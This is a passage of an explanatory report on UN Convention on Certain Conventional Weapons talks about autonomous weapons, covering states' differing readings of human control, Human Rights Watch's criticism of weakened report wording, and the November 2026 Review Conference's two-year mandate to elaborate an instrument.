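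The United Kingdom, the ICRC and Türkiye agree that the text does not require someone to steer or watch the weapon at every moment. They differ over what people must ensure instead. In the United Kingdom's reading, people must link legal judgements to the measures that carry them out. The ICRC wants them to have enough control to anticipate, direct and limit the weapon's effects. In Türkiye's reading, the answer depends on each state's existing obligations. If the officer launched a munition with no radio link to search the valley for six hours, the ICRC would have strong grounds to object, while Türkiye could reply that the officer had authorised the mission's parameters.

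According to Human Rights Watch, states including Russia and the United States weakened provisions that had wide support. By its account, the final report:

- removes references to the weapons' design and development;
- refers only to IHL instead of to international law as a whole;
- removes the reference to ethical considerations;
- no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

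Human Rights Watch and the Chair describe the second change differently. The Chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", comes from the CCW's preamble and was part of an American proposal. It includes IHL and, as Norway read it, human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. The American wording narrows the text, but perhaps by less than Human Rights Watch suggests.

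The loss of the four technical terms may matter more for an officer's judgement. In the debate of 2 September, recorded in another United Nations transcript, Mexico called predictability, explainability and traceability foundations of meaningful human control. The United Kingdom explained that "traceable" usually means that someone can reconstruct a system's data and the logic behind its outputs. An investigator would need this to find out why a munition had matched a civilian radar. The remaining requirement that people can understand the weapons' anticipated effects partly overlaps with the lost terms, but an army could more easily claim to have met it with a short briefing than with test results.

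Removing design and development takes the text further from the engineers who choose a weapon's sensors and write its software. The text still involves them, because Türkiye's statement shows that the nearly final version included legal reviews of weapons. At the preparatory meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute, but it still considered the report a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch also considered it a solid basis, and counted 76 states in favour of starting negotiations. Seventy of them were among the 128 parties to the CCW, a 55% majority, but under a consensus rule they could not start negotiations by themselves.

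### The November Review Conference

The GGE recommended that the parties endorse its text at the CCW's Review Conference, which met from 16 to 20 November 2026, and decide there how to continue. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. They argued that without a mandate to negotiate, talks would stall while armed forces continued to develop and deploy the weapons.

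The conference instead agreed in the early hours of 21 November to give the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, says the president told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". RTS also reported that most countries supported a binding agreement and that the United States and Russia opposed one. The experts may recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

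Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted its limits. Anews reports that the UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Nakamitsu stressed that states could still choose to write one. The conference's president also welcomed the result, which followed more than ten years of discussion.

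The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to start treaty negotiations at once. It pointed to a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, which 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the previous month. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down" and warned that armed forces were already using the technology. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch criticised the conference for failing to set out the steps needed to adopt new rules.
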